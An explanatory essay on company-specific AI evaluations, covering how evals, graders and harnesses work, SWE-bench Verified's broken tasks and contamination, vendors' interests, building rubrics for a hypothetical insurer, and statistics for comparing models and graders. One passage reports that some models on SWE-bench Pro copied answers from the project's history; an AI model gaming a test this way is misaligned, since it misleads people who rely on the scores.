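# Company-specific AI evaluations as a business asset, and the case for evaluations that outsiders can read

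## What company-specific evaluations are and what is claimed for them

A company-specific evaluation is a set of tests that a company builds from its own work and uses to judge AI systems. A law firm might test whether a model finds the risky clauses in the kind of contract its clients sign. A software company might test it on bugs from its own code. Companies usually keep these tests private. Anyone can read the results of a public benchmark, and often its tasks, so people can compare many models on the same work. AI developers cite public benchmarks when they release a model, and many buyers have used them to choose one.

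Since about 2025, consultants, executives and AI companies have been telling businesses to write their own AI tests. Some now call the accumulated tests one of the most valuable AI assets a company can own. Others worry that if every company tests in private, buyers, courts and the public cannot compare the products on sale, and they think somebody neutral has to compare them.

### The parts of an evaluation

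An evaluation, or "eval", gives an AI system a set of tasks and applies a rule to score the results. The developer documentation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a minimal example in which an IT help desk wants a model to sort incoming tickets into Hardware, Software or Other. Someone collects three tickets and labels them by hand. A monitor that won't turn on is Hardware, trouble exiting the text editor vim is Software, and a question about the best restaurants in Cleveland is Other. The model is told to answer each ticket with one word, and a program checks whether that word matches the human label. If all three match, the score is 100%.

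Each ticket with its label is a test case, and the whole collection is the company's test suite. The program that compares the words is the grader. A person or another AI model can also grade, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of what a good result must contain and must avoid. A task needs one of these graders when it has no single right answer, as when the help desk also wants the model to write the reply. Even the sorting task involves some judgement, because somebody at the company has to decide whether "my laptop is slow" counts as Hardware or Software, and the label records that decision.

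The help desk tests a model together with its instruction, but most businesses put much more than an instruction around a model. The surrounding software, which gives the model its instructions, data and tools, is called a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that testing an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) means testing the harness and the model together. The harness can make a large difference to the score. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks on one coding benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. On a related benchmark, the testing firm Vals AI measured GPT 5.5 at 82.6% in a bare harness with a single tool and at 76.4% inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. A published score therefore applies to a model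 in one harness, and a buyer will usually run the model in a different one.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Both of those coding results come from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, and its best-known member shows how a public score can lose its value for buyers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 tasks, each taken from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system being tested is given the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes every test in two groups of automated tests, which are hidden from the system. One group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is solved, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

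OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task, and eliminated 68.3% of the tasks based on their reviews. It kept 500, of which GPT-4o solved 33.2% at launch. OpenAI warned in the announcement that the internet text used to train models probably included the tasks, since all of them came from public code.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found material flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. In one task, the hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`,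 but the problem report never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

The other problem was contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change and its line numbers. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

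The flaws and the contamination make the later scores look odd. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed, compared with an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%. That is at most 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. Perhaps it was very good at guessing what the hidden tests required, but contamination seems the more likely explanation.

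By then the benchmark was saturated: models scored so high that it no longer separated them, and Vals AI had stopped running it on new models. Seven models scored between 95% and 97%, a spread of ten tasks. Their cost per task ranged from $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $2.05 for Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest score of the seven. A company can't tell from this table whether the more expensive model is worth twenty times the price for its own code.

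Even an honest pass of the benchmark meant less than buyers might have supposed. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes without being told who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some fixes broke other code or did not solve the problem, and others fell short of the project's standards for good code. METR does not read this as a limit on what models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and better prompting might fix much of the problem.

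The adjustment matters for anyone who plans to replace a public grader with in-house experts, because expert judgement is noisy, even though it comes closer to the standard a company cares about. METR also gave the maintainers human-written fixes that the same projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. It also called for more benchmarks with privately written tasks, such as its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Within a year, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and it retracted its recommendation. The top score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis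 had already dropped Pro from its index of coding agents because some models were copying the answer from the project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the test that replaced Pro in the index raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

Contamination does favor testing in private, but private tests can have broken tasks too. OpenAI traced the broken tasks largely to their origin in records that engineers had written for one another, not as test questions. A company that turns its old tickets and case files into tests starts from the same kind of record. Keeping the tests secret doesn't fix a bad grader, and it leaves fewer people able to notice one. Because Pro's tasks were public, an outsider was able to audit 100 of them and warn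 against the switch one day after OpenAI recommended it, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

### Who gives the advice, and what they sell

The advice to write one's own tests predates the problems with SWE-bench. In the Fortune commentary *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025) told executives that graduate-level science questions and school mathematics contests do not show how well a model will work as a customer-service chatbot. They advised companies to test on real customer queries and documents, have experts review a sample of outputs blind, and weigh accuracy against speed and cost. They cited Salesforce as an example to follow because it had built an internal benchmark for tasks such as finding sales prospects and summarising service cases. They made an exception for coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which they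 thought valuable to companies with coding applications, though OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified within the year.

Candelon and colleagues treated the tests as a way to choose a model well. The description of them as an asset came that November in OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for business leaders that calls company-specific evaluations "contextual evals". The primer describes a loop in which a company logs what its AI system does, sends the doubtful or costly cases to its experts, and adds their judgments to the tests. OpenAI wrote that the resulting dataset is "hard to copy" and a "valuable asset".

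By May 2026 the claim had grown again. In TheSequence's *Every Company's Last eXam* (2026), Jesus Rodriguez called evaluation the fourth pillar of modern AI, beside compute, data and models. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions that researchers assembled after older tests had become too easy. That benchmark later needed corrections. Rodriguez wants every company to keep an up-to-date private exam covering its most valuable and riskiest work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that private evals "may be the biggest IP", in an interview quoted in AI Interview Wiki's *Evals 即护城河 · Evals as Moat* (2026).

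Nearly everyone making these claims has something to sell. Of the four Fortune authors, two work for Boston Consulting Group, François Candelon is a partner in a private equity firm, and Theodoros Evgeniou is a business-school professor who co-founded a trust and safety company. The article discloses that some companies it mentions are clients of the authors' employers. OpenAI sells the models companies would test. It also ran a hosted evaluation service, but its notice to developers set the closure for 30 November 2026 and directed customers to a tool called Promptfoo. Rodriguez co-founded LayerLens, according to another founder in *On AI Benchmarking. Q&A with Archie Chaudhury and Ramesh Chitor*, and LayerLens' *About Us* page advertises a platform for running evaluations. Rodriguez names the company in the essay's opening lines and says the essay is not about it.

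The Fortune article and OpenAI's primer both argue from experience and examples, and neither measures whether companies with their own tests chose better models or paid less for them. Their claims could still be right, even though they come from interested parties.

### The two claims

The stronger form of the advice is that a company's test suite contains its knowledge of its own work, and therefore determines which models the company can trust and what it should pay for them. This claim combines three propositions, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

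One claim is that a company's own tests predict how well an AI system will do the company's work better than public scores can. This is plausible because METR's maintainers applied local standards that the public grader missed. But a misleading public score does not make a private one accurate, and a private suite can be small, out of date or badly graded. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare both kinds of score with how the system performed once in use.

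Another claim is that company-specific evaluations give buyers bargaining power. Anthropic, which sells models, writes that when a stronger model appears, teams with evals can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Candelon and colleagues expect companies with their own tests to avoid paying premium prices for top models. A buyer who can show within days that a ten-cent model does the job as well as a two-dollar one can credibly threaten to leave. The threat is weaker if the company's harness or contracts tie it to one supplier, even if its tests are good.

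The last claim is that the suite is hard to copy, which the vendors' own guidance gives some reason to doubt. Anthropic advises that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures make a great start, and a competitor could presumably assemble those too. The years of expert verdicts that OpenAI's loop would accumulate are probably the hardest part to copy. But a rival may have no use for them, because its work is different and needs different tests. A suite could therefore predict very well and save its owner money every year without giving it a lasting advantage over competitors.

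The other claim is that the AI industry needs neutral, legible evaluations of its products. Neutral means that the evaluators neither sell the products nor depend on the results, and legible means that the results are reported fully enough for an outsider to judge what a score shows. Researchers at Stanford have argued for legibility. A private suite, however good, informs only its owner, and not a small firm that can't afford to build one or a customer who wants to know whether the chatbot that refused a refund works well.

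A company could accept both claims, using neutral results to see what is on the market and its own suite to choose. LayerLens sells to meet both needs. Rodriguez's essay calls for private exams, while LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* argues for outside evaluators with no financial tie to the model's maker. It objects that OpenAI sends its customers to Promptfoo, a tool OpenAI owns. The two claims conflict over secrecy. A suite that is valuable because nobody can copy it has to stay hidden, but outsiders cannot judge a score without seeing something of the tests behind it.

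## How to turn a company's knowledge of its work into tests

OpenAI's primer for business leaders describes a three-stage procedure: specify, measure and improve. A small team, made up of engineers and people who know the work, writes down what the AI system is for and what success looks like at each step. The team collects dozens of example inputs, each paired with the output it would want, into what OpenAI calls the golden set. The team then tests the system under conditions close to real use, fixes what goes wrong, and keeps adding cases after launch.

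Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend almost the opposite order. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, they advise a team to read its system's outputs before writing a detailed rubric. They sell a course on evaluation, but no AI models. The two procedures are closer than they look, since OpenAI also wants the team to review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version. The two sides disagree about how well anyone can describe good work before seeing the system do it badly.

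A hypothetical home insurer uses AI to draft replies to customers who dispute a decision on their claim. A claims handler reads every draft before it goes out.

### Choosing one workflow

OpenAI suggests stating the system's purpose in one plain sentence, such as turning promising sales emails into scheduled product demonstrations. The purpose should be narrow, because a model's performance can vary widely within one profession. Raykar notes in *Minimum Viable Benchmark* that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on LegalBench, a public test that resembles a law exam, but 39th on CaseLaw, which more closely resembles legal practice. Raykar acknowledges that CaseLaw may have flaws, but a law firm that set out to test "legal work" would still not know which result to believe.

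For the insurer, "replies to disputed home claims" is a narrow enough task that one experienced handler can judge any draft, while "customer service" would be too broad. Husain and Shankar suspect that a product is meant to do too much if a company needs five specialists to judge a single output. The insurer chose disputes over routine letters, which would have supplied more examples faster, because a wrong refusal does more harm than a clumsy acknowledgement.

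### Reading traces before writing rules

A trace is the record of what an AI system did on a task, including the documents it retrieved, the tools it used and any corrections a person made. Husain and Shankar suggest gathering about 100 varied traces. A reviewer who knows the work reads at least the first 30 without AI help, because an AI agent's guesses can bias the review. The reviewer writes a free-form comment on what is wrong with each trace, usually stopping at the first failure because early errors tend to cause later ones. The reviewer then groups similar comments, counts each group, and keeps reading traces until no new kinds of failure appear. After the first 30, an agent can help by searching for more examples of the failures already found. Raykar's version needs only a couple of hours and a spreadsheet with columns for inputs, outputs and comments.

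Husain and Shankar put the reading first because of what they call criteria drift, in which people change their minds about what good work is as they see more of it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes this happening in an educational chatbot project. The teaching experts compared the chatbot's answers with an AI grader's scores, found they disagreed with the grader, and made their criteria more descriptive.

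OpenAI's order also helps guard against treating whatever the system does fluently as the standard, which can happen when a team begins with the outputs. Husain and Shankar themselves make an exception for constraints that a company knows in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. So the insurer can write down on the first day that no letter may disclose another customer's details. To find unwritten rules, it will probably have to watch an experienced handler object to a draft.

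A team that skips the reading writes tests for failures it has imagined. The system passes nearly all of these tests, but the handlers keep rewriting its letters.

### What experts can write down

"Encoding task knowledge" means turning the judgements that experienced staff make from habit into rules or examples that a grader can apply. Some of this knowledge is already partly written down in private files. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report that many of the Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims had built their own question banks. When a claim needed more facts, they searched their bank for a question, pasted it in and edited it to fit.

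A judgement is easiest to encode when it depends on a specific condition, such as what evidence a handler needs before refusing a claim, or what size of payment needs a manager's approval. It can then be written into the rubric as a yes-or-no question. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for office work, draws on an OpenAI finding that AI models are more accurate at checking one specific claim, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at rating a reply's overall quality. Its rubrics also have a mandatory tier, and strengths elsewhere can't make up for a failure in that tier.

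Rubrics written for one case seem to work better than general ones. In *RubricRAG* (2026), several AI graders were better at picking the good answer to a medical question when they had a rubric for that question than when they had a general rubric or none. But such rubrics take a lot of work to write. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in the medical benchmark HealthBench, or nearly ten for each conversation. KWBench's author saved effort by having at least three AI models draft each rubric and then picking the best lines. A company can do the same, but the models work from what is already written down, so they will tend to miss the unwritten rules that the company most needs to capture.

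A rubric can also require checks that experts usually skip. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts tried a system that answers questions from research papers. When it gave full citations, only one expert set out to check that they were correct. A rubric line requiring a citation check would have made the other nine check them too.

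Other judgements are hard to write down. A handler may be sure that a letter will enrage the customer without being able to say which sentence will do it. OpenAI warns that rubrics can give too much weight to superficial items, and that some qualities are difficult or impossible to measure. A company can instead ask experts only which of two outputs is better. Magesh and colleagues did this with an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Six reviewers compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing whether a person, the AI or both had written them, and chose the one that would be better to send. They made 1,598 comparisons without anyone having to define a good question. The drawback for a company deciding whether to release a system is that the better of two letters may still be unfit to send.

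Experts can disagree even when they use the same rubric. In a July presentation on insurance claims from the association of US insurance regulators (NAIC, 2026), two clinicians used the same rubric to score information that an AI had extracted from synthetic claim files. Their weighted kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third reviewer settled the disputes. Husain and Shankar prefer to avoid this problem by giving one expert the final word. When a company needs several experts, they recommend that the experts label the same examples separately, discuss their differences, add a rule to the rubric that would have settled them, and relabel the affected examples.

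Relying on a single expert is quick and consistent, but the company may end up testing for one person's habits. It will notice this when other claims handlers keep rewriting drafts that passed. Some disagreements between experts arise because the company has no rule, as when one senior handler would pay a claim and another would refuse it. A manager then has to make the rule, because rewording the rubric wouldn't settle the disagreement and averaging the two scores would hide it.

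The rubric also needs a rule for conflicts between its criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two travel plans, one that lists two options with their costs and one that makes a single concise recommendation. A rubric that rewards both detail and brevity does not determine which plan is better. In such cases, AI graders without step-by-step reasoning applied their own rule and preferred whichever answer met more of the criteria.

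### One disputed claim in full

The insurer has refused a claim for a ruined kitchen floor. The customer left home on 2 May and came back on 23 May to find the floor soaked. The plumber's invoice reads: "Slow leak at dishwasher joint, about three weeks. Joint replaced." Clause 4.2 of the policy excludes damage from any leak that lasts more than 14 days. On 10 June the customer writes to object that nobody can report a leak in an empty house.

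Experienced handlers don't apply clause 4.2 as it stands, although the manual requires it. If the house was empty, they wait until they know whether the leak began before the customer left, because only then could the customer have noticed it. They ask for photographs from before the repair, or ask whether the floorboards had rotted, since rot takes longer than three weeks. This rule isn't in any manual, and the team learned of it only when a senior handler rejected a draft that everyone else thought was fine and a colleague asked why.

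The right reply is therefore to ask, and neither to pay nor to refuse. The test case consists of the customer's letter, the policy, the invoice, the original refusal and a rubric of six lines. This draft passes:

> Thank you for your letter. We have not yet decided your dispute. Clause 4.2 of your policy excludes damage from a leak that lasts more than 14 days, and your plumber estimated that this one lasted about three weeks. You were away for that time, so we need to know whether the leak had started before you left on 2 May. Please send us any photographs from before the repair, or ask your plumber whether the floorboards were rotten. Priya Shah is handling your case and will write to you within five working days of your reply.

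This one fails:

> Thank you for your letter. We are sorry about the damage to your kitchen. Clause 4.2 of your policy excludes damage from a leak that lasts more than 14 days, and according to your plumber's invoice, this one lasted about three weeks. We understand that you were away, but the policy makes no exception for absence, so our decision stands. If you would like a formal review, please write to Daniel Reed by 30 June.

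| Rubric line | Mandatory | Grader | Asking draft | Refusing draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confirms the refusal nor promises payment | Yes | Expert or AI | Pass | Fail |
| Asks for evidence of whether the leak began before 2 May | Yes | Expert or AI | Pass | Fail |
| Cites clause 4.2 and the 14-day limit | Yes | Program | Pass | Pass |
| Responds to the customer's point about being away | No | Expert or AI | Pass | Pass |
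| Gives a named contact and a time limit for the next step | No | Program | Pass | Pass |
| Is polite and does not blame the customer | No | Expert or AI | Pass | Pass |

The refusing draft contains no factual errors and would probably do well on a general test of accuracy and courtesy. It meets four of the six lines but fails because the insurer has decided that missing a mandatory line outweighs everything else.

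The expert should record the reason along with the verdict. Willison (2024) passes on Husain's advice to make this comment detailed enough for a new employee to understand. In this case, it might read: "The house was empty, so we don't know yet whether the customer could have noticed the leak. Ask before refusing."

### Choosing the other cases

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* recommends a few hundred well-chosen inputs, including some with incomplete, wrong or irrelevant information. Husain and Shankar find that a set for repeated use often grows to 100 or more. The number a company needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect, but the mix of cases also matters. Ordinary disputes show how the system will do on most days. OpenAI advises adding rare but high-stakes cases, and inventing them if necessary. The insurer should score these separately,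 because if a third of the test cases involve a lawyer's letter or a death in the family, the overall score won't show what share of next month's letters will be good. Raykar adds that tasks should vary in difficulty, or one new model may solve nearly all of them.

A draft passes the kitchen-floor case by asking for more evidence. If every case worked this way, a system that answered every letter with a request for photographs would get full marks. Husain and Shankar recommend roughly equal numbers of questions that the system can answer from the information it has and questions that it can't. So the insurer adds a second case with the same clause, in which the customer was at home throughout and the photographs show rotten boards. The draft should uphold the refusal, and it fails if it asks for more evidence. In another case, the customer's brother asks for a copy of the claim file, and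 the draft should decline until the customer agrees. Officials in Colorado could also decide that a claim needed no follow-up, and did so 13% of the time. The reviewers judged that choice against the questionnaires that other officials had written for the same claim.

Old case files are an unreliable source of correct answers because they record what people sent, which may not be what they should have sent. Magesh and colleagues had reviewers compare the questionnaires that officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent for the same claims. The reviewers preferred the new ones 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled or careful, and they had no backlog to clear. A company that copies its old letters into the golden set could be using rushed work as its standard.

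A company with a new product has no past files to turn into tests. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes how the company built test sets from the queries of employees trying out its Dash product and from questions an AI model wrote using widely shared files. Husain and Shankar accept invented questions as a way to start, but warn that such questions miss important details in specialised fields such as law and medicine. The same is probably true of insurance disputes.

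### Choosing graders

A program is the cheapest grader and works for anything that can be checked with a fixed rule. If an assistant should have saved a new contact, a program can check that the database has exactly one matching record. An AI grader can handle rubric lines that need judgement, but experts have to label examples first. Husain and Shankar plan on 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, and on a separate AI grader for each type. Experts are slow and expensive, but they can notice problems that the rubric doesn't cover. OpenAI wants them to keep auditing the AI graders, which make mistakes.

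Companies also use substitutes for experts. In the educational chatbot project, the developers eventually rated answers themselves because they had worked closely with the experts and thought they had a fair sense of how the experts would judge. That saves time, but unless an expert rates some of the same answers, nobody will know whether the developers' ratings match an expert's.

Asking users whether they like the tool is easier still, but the Colorado trial shows that their answers can be misleading. All eight officials called the AI tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But across 788 drafts on 200 past claims, it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the blind reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. The tool may help more under real caseloads. Reviewers tended to prefer its unedited drafts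 to the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, although they made only 90 comparisons.

### Morgan Stanley's assistant

Morgan Stanley has described its own testing in some detail. *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025) presents an interview with Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's work on generative AI. Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to large companies, hosted the interview.

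The bank wanted an assistant that could answer financial advisers' questions from internal documents. Its older assistants relied on 10,000 prepared answers, which had taken several years to write and covered only 10 to 20% of what people asked. The first version built on a language model was ready in September 2022, and the bank piloted it for nine months.

Elliott's team soon found that it could not grade the answers. The steps for opening a client account looked right to Elliott, who had never been an adviser and could not tell whether a critical one was missing. So the team had advisers and their support staff ask questions, rate the answers and sort the bad ones as inaccurate, incomplete or made up. Once the assistant had to cite its sources, many failures turned out to be problems with the document search, not the language model. The team also tried running a thousand questions through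 an automatic measure of text similarity but learned nothing from it. The team settled on 500 questions and reran them whenever it changed the system.

To convince the bank's leaders, the team gave the assistant and a human expert the same 25 questions and an hour to answer them. The assistant answered all 25, the expert ran out of time, and Elliott says the assistant's answers were much better. The test was small, and it favoured speed because it allowed less than two and a half minutes per question. But it persuaded the leaders to compare the assistant with people instead of with perfection. The team wanted the assistant to give good answers 80% of the time before releasing it to staff. At the time of the interview, the bank had not let such a system deal directly with clients.

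After launch, annotators graded about a hundred of each day's interactions against a rubric. They checked whether the answer was accurate and complete, and whether the assistant had found the best article. They also sorted failures by cause, so if the assistant stopped retrieving recent articles, the team knew to look for a broken date filter. AI graders extended the review to thousands of interactions.

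OpenAI, the supplier, gives more flattering figures. Its *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* reports that over 98% of adviser teams use the assistant and that "access to documents" rose from 20% to 80%, but doesn't explain what the second figure measures. Neither figure shows how often the answers are right. OpenAI's accounts also differ on which evaluations the bank ran first. *AI in the Enterprise* lists translation among the first three, along with summarisation and a comparison with expert advisers, while the customer story says translation came after summarisation. Elliott's account is more useful to a company that wants to copy the method, because it includes what failed.

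Elliott agreed that a company should have a full set of tests before it starts building. Sam Denton of Scale AI disagreed, arguing that people learn so much once they use a system. Morgan Stanley's experience seems to support Denton's view, since the team found its categories of failure by watching the pilot.

The insurer's handlers correct the drafts before sending them, and these corrections are a richer source of new tests than a daily sample. When a handler rewrites a draft that would have passed the tests, the team should find out why and add the case. The team should also read some letters at random, as Husain and Shankar advise, because corrections reveal only the problems that handlers notice.

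### Why firms and experts may hold back

All of this depends on people being willing to explain how they work. Brendan Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, which recruits experts to write tests and training material for AI developers. In a September 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, quoted by AI Interview Wiki, Foody described some firms as "almost fearful, not wanting to engage, not wanting to eval their businesses". Foody said this was because the results would be evidence that AI was automating what they sell.

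Foody gave no count of such firms and has a financial interest in the subject, since Mercor earns money when companies commission expert work. In Fortune (2025), Foody argues that AI moves people into new work, such as teaching machines, rather than eliminating labour. Fear may keep some firms from evaluating AI, but more probably avoid it because it is tedious. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that teams often skip studying outputs because it is slow and laborious, and Raykar has seen teams put off collecting data until something has gone badly wrong.

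Foody was talking about firms, but an individual expert has a more personal reason to hesitate. If a claims handler explains the empty-house rule, the insurer can more easily manage with fewer handlers. The Colorado officials showed no reluctance, but the agency chose them partly because they were interested, and nobody asked them to write down their rules. The researchers instead trained the tool on 46,000 examples from claims that the most experienced officials had handled.

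So an employer can get some of its experts' knowledge without their help. But records show what an expert did, and usually not why. In the insurer's files, the empty-house rule would appear only as scattered requests for photographs, and someone would have to explain the rule before it could become a mandatory line.

Paying staff extra to write tests might help. Foody put Mercor's median rate for experts at $95 an hour, with some earning $500, while a company may well expect its own staff to write tests on top of their normal work. Outside experts can't replace them, because a claims specialist from elsewhere would know how insurers treat leaks but not how this insurer treats empty houses. Husain and Shankar advise giving one expert the final say over quality, and that authority may also make the extra work more attractive. None of this will reassure claims handlers who expect the project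 to end in redundancies, and they may be right. They can cooperate politely and still leave out what matters most. The company should suspect this if its finished rubrics contain only what is already in the manual.

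## How to tell whether the scores can be relied on

The insurer now has 400 test cases and has run two AI models on all of them. Model A's letters pass in 88% of the cases and model B's in 83%. The five-point gap could mean customers would get better letters from A. It could also come from luck in the choice of cases, from an AI grader that favours A's style, or from the weeks the team spent adjusting the prompt while testing A.

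### Whether 400 cases are enough

Two percentages leave out the most useful information, which is how the models did on the same cases.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 312 | 40 | 352 |
| A fails | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

The models got the same result on 340 cases, so A's lead comes from the other 60, where A did better on 40 and B on 20. If the models were equally good, each of those 60 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen between one and two times in a hundred.

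To estimate the size of the lead, give each case a value of +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if the models get the same result. The 400 values average 20/400, which is the five-point lead. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 60/400 − (20/400)². Dividing the variance by the number of cases and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the lead would move if the insurer drew another 400 cases from the same pool:

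√(60 − 20²/400) / 400 = √59 / 400 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so A's lead is probably between 1.2 and 8.8 points. The insurer can be fairly confident that A is better on cases like these, but much less confident that its lead is large enough to justify a higher price.

Models A and B should be compared case by case, because both do well on many of the same letters. Treating the results as if they came from different sets of cases raises the standard error of A's lead from 1.9 points to 2.5. Calculating a separate interval for each model is a common mistake that also ignores this similarity. A's interval runs from about 85% to 91% and B's from about 79% to 87%, so a manager who saw only these overlapping ranges might call the result a tie. A company should therefore keep the result of every case, not just the percentages.

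With 100 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from −2.5 to 12.5 points, so B might be the better model. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. Published results can be just as uncertain. In METR (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on real coding problems 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which an insurer's cases may not be. One burst water main can produce dozens of nearly identical disputes. If the 400 cases were 200 disputes, each listed twice under different names, the standard error would rise to 2.7 points and the interval would include zero. The team can check for this by sorting the cases by event and by policy clause, then counting near-copies as one case.

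### Whether the cases resemble the real work

A large sample can give a precise score that is still misleading if it contains the wrong letters. Suppose 100 of the 400 cases concern leaks because the team found leaks interesting. A passes 92 of these and B passes 67. On the other 300 cases, B is slightly ahead, with 265 passes to A's 260. The totals are still 352 for A and 332 for B.

If leaks made up only 10% of the letters the insurer actually sends, weighting the scores to match would shrink A's lead from five points to one. The standard error would not show this, because it measures how much the lead would vary between samples with just as many leaks.

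The insurer can check whether the test suite has the same mix of letters as its actual work by sorting last quarter's letters by type and comparing the shares. If the shares differ, it can reweight the scores without rerunning the tests. The weighted lead may then depend on a few test cases of a common type, and if so, the team needs more cases of that type.

### Whether the grader agrees with the experts

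The figures so far are correct only if the letters marked as passes deserved to pass. If an AI model did the marking, experienced handlers need to mark a sample of the same letters without seeing the model's verdicts. The team should then count false passes (bad letters the model accepted) separately from false fails (good letters it rejected). The insurer should worry more about false passes, since they can hide wrongful refusals.

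The sample needs plenty of bad letters. If 88% of A's letters are good, a random hundred will contain only about 12 bad ones, which is too few to show how often the grader misses them. The team can add failures from older versions of the system. It should also leave out any letters it used to write the grader's instructions, because the grader would probably do better on those than on new ones.

Simple agreement is a poor measure. A grader that passed every letter would agree with the handlers on 88% of A's letters and be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

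kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A thesis written at the Dutch telecommunications company KPN shows how much difference the correction can make. Retolaza Ardanaz (2026), in *Scalable Oversight*, tested automatic checks on 45 AI-generated summaries of customer calls. Human reviewers passed 12 of the summaries, failed 20 and left 13 as too ambiguous to decide. On the 32 that they did decide, the better of two factual-accuracy checks gave these results:

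| | Reviewers failed it | Reviewers passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Check failed it | 16 | 7 |
| Check passed it | 4 | 5 |

The check caught 80% of the bad summaries but also failed 58% of the good ones. It agreed with the reviewers on 21 of the 32 summaries (66%). Since the reviewers failed 20 summaries and the check failed 23, chance alone would produce 55% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23. A check that failed every summary would have agreed with the reviewers 63% of the time. No setting of the other check did better than chance.

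Retolaza Ardanaz wanted to catch at least 80% of the bad summaries while failing no more than 25% of the good ones, and neither check could do both. The results may overstate the better check's accuracy, because Retolaza Ardanaz chose its pass mark using the same 32 summaries and left out the 13 hardest. But with only 12 good summaries, the true rate of false fails could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The thesis also reports a kappa of 0.93 for a "proxy" version of this check on the same cases. That is hard to reconcile with 0.23, and the lower figure is safer to use because the error counts support it.

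A grader that did well elsewhere may do poorly on a company's own material. In the thesis, a ready-made measure of answer correctness from the evaluation platform OpenLayer had a kappa of 0.29 on the KPN summaries and a perfect 1.00 on 100 public cases. The comparison is imperfect because the public cases came from only 34 original rows of data, and their reference verdicts came from other automatic measures, not people. Still, a company that had looked only at the public result would have greatly overestimated how well the measure would do on the KPN summaries.

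A kappa of 1 may be out of reach for any grader, since the two clinicians in the regulators' presentation reached only 0.53 with each other. If two handlers often disagree about the same letters, the insurer needs to clarify the rubric before looking for a better grader.

Grader errors also distort the gap between models. If a share *p* of a model's letters is good, and the grader has a false-fail rate *f* and a false-pass rate *g*, the model's score will be:

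p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + p(1 − f − g)

If the error rates f and g are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − f − g). With the KPN check's error rates, a true gap of ten points would look like about two.

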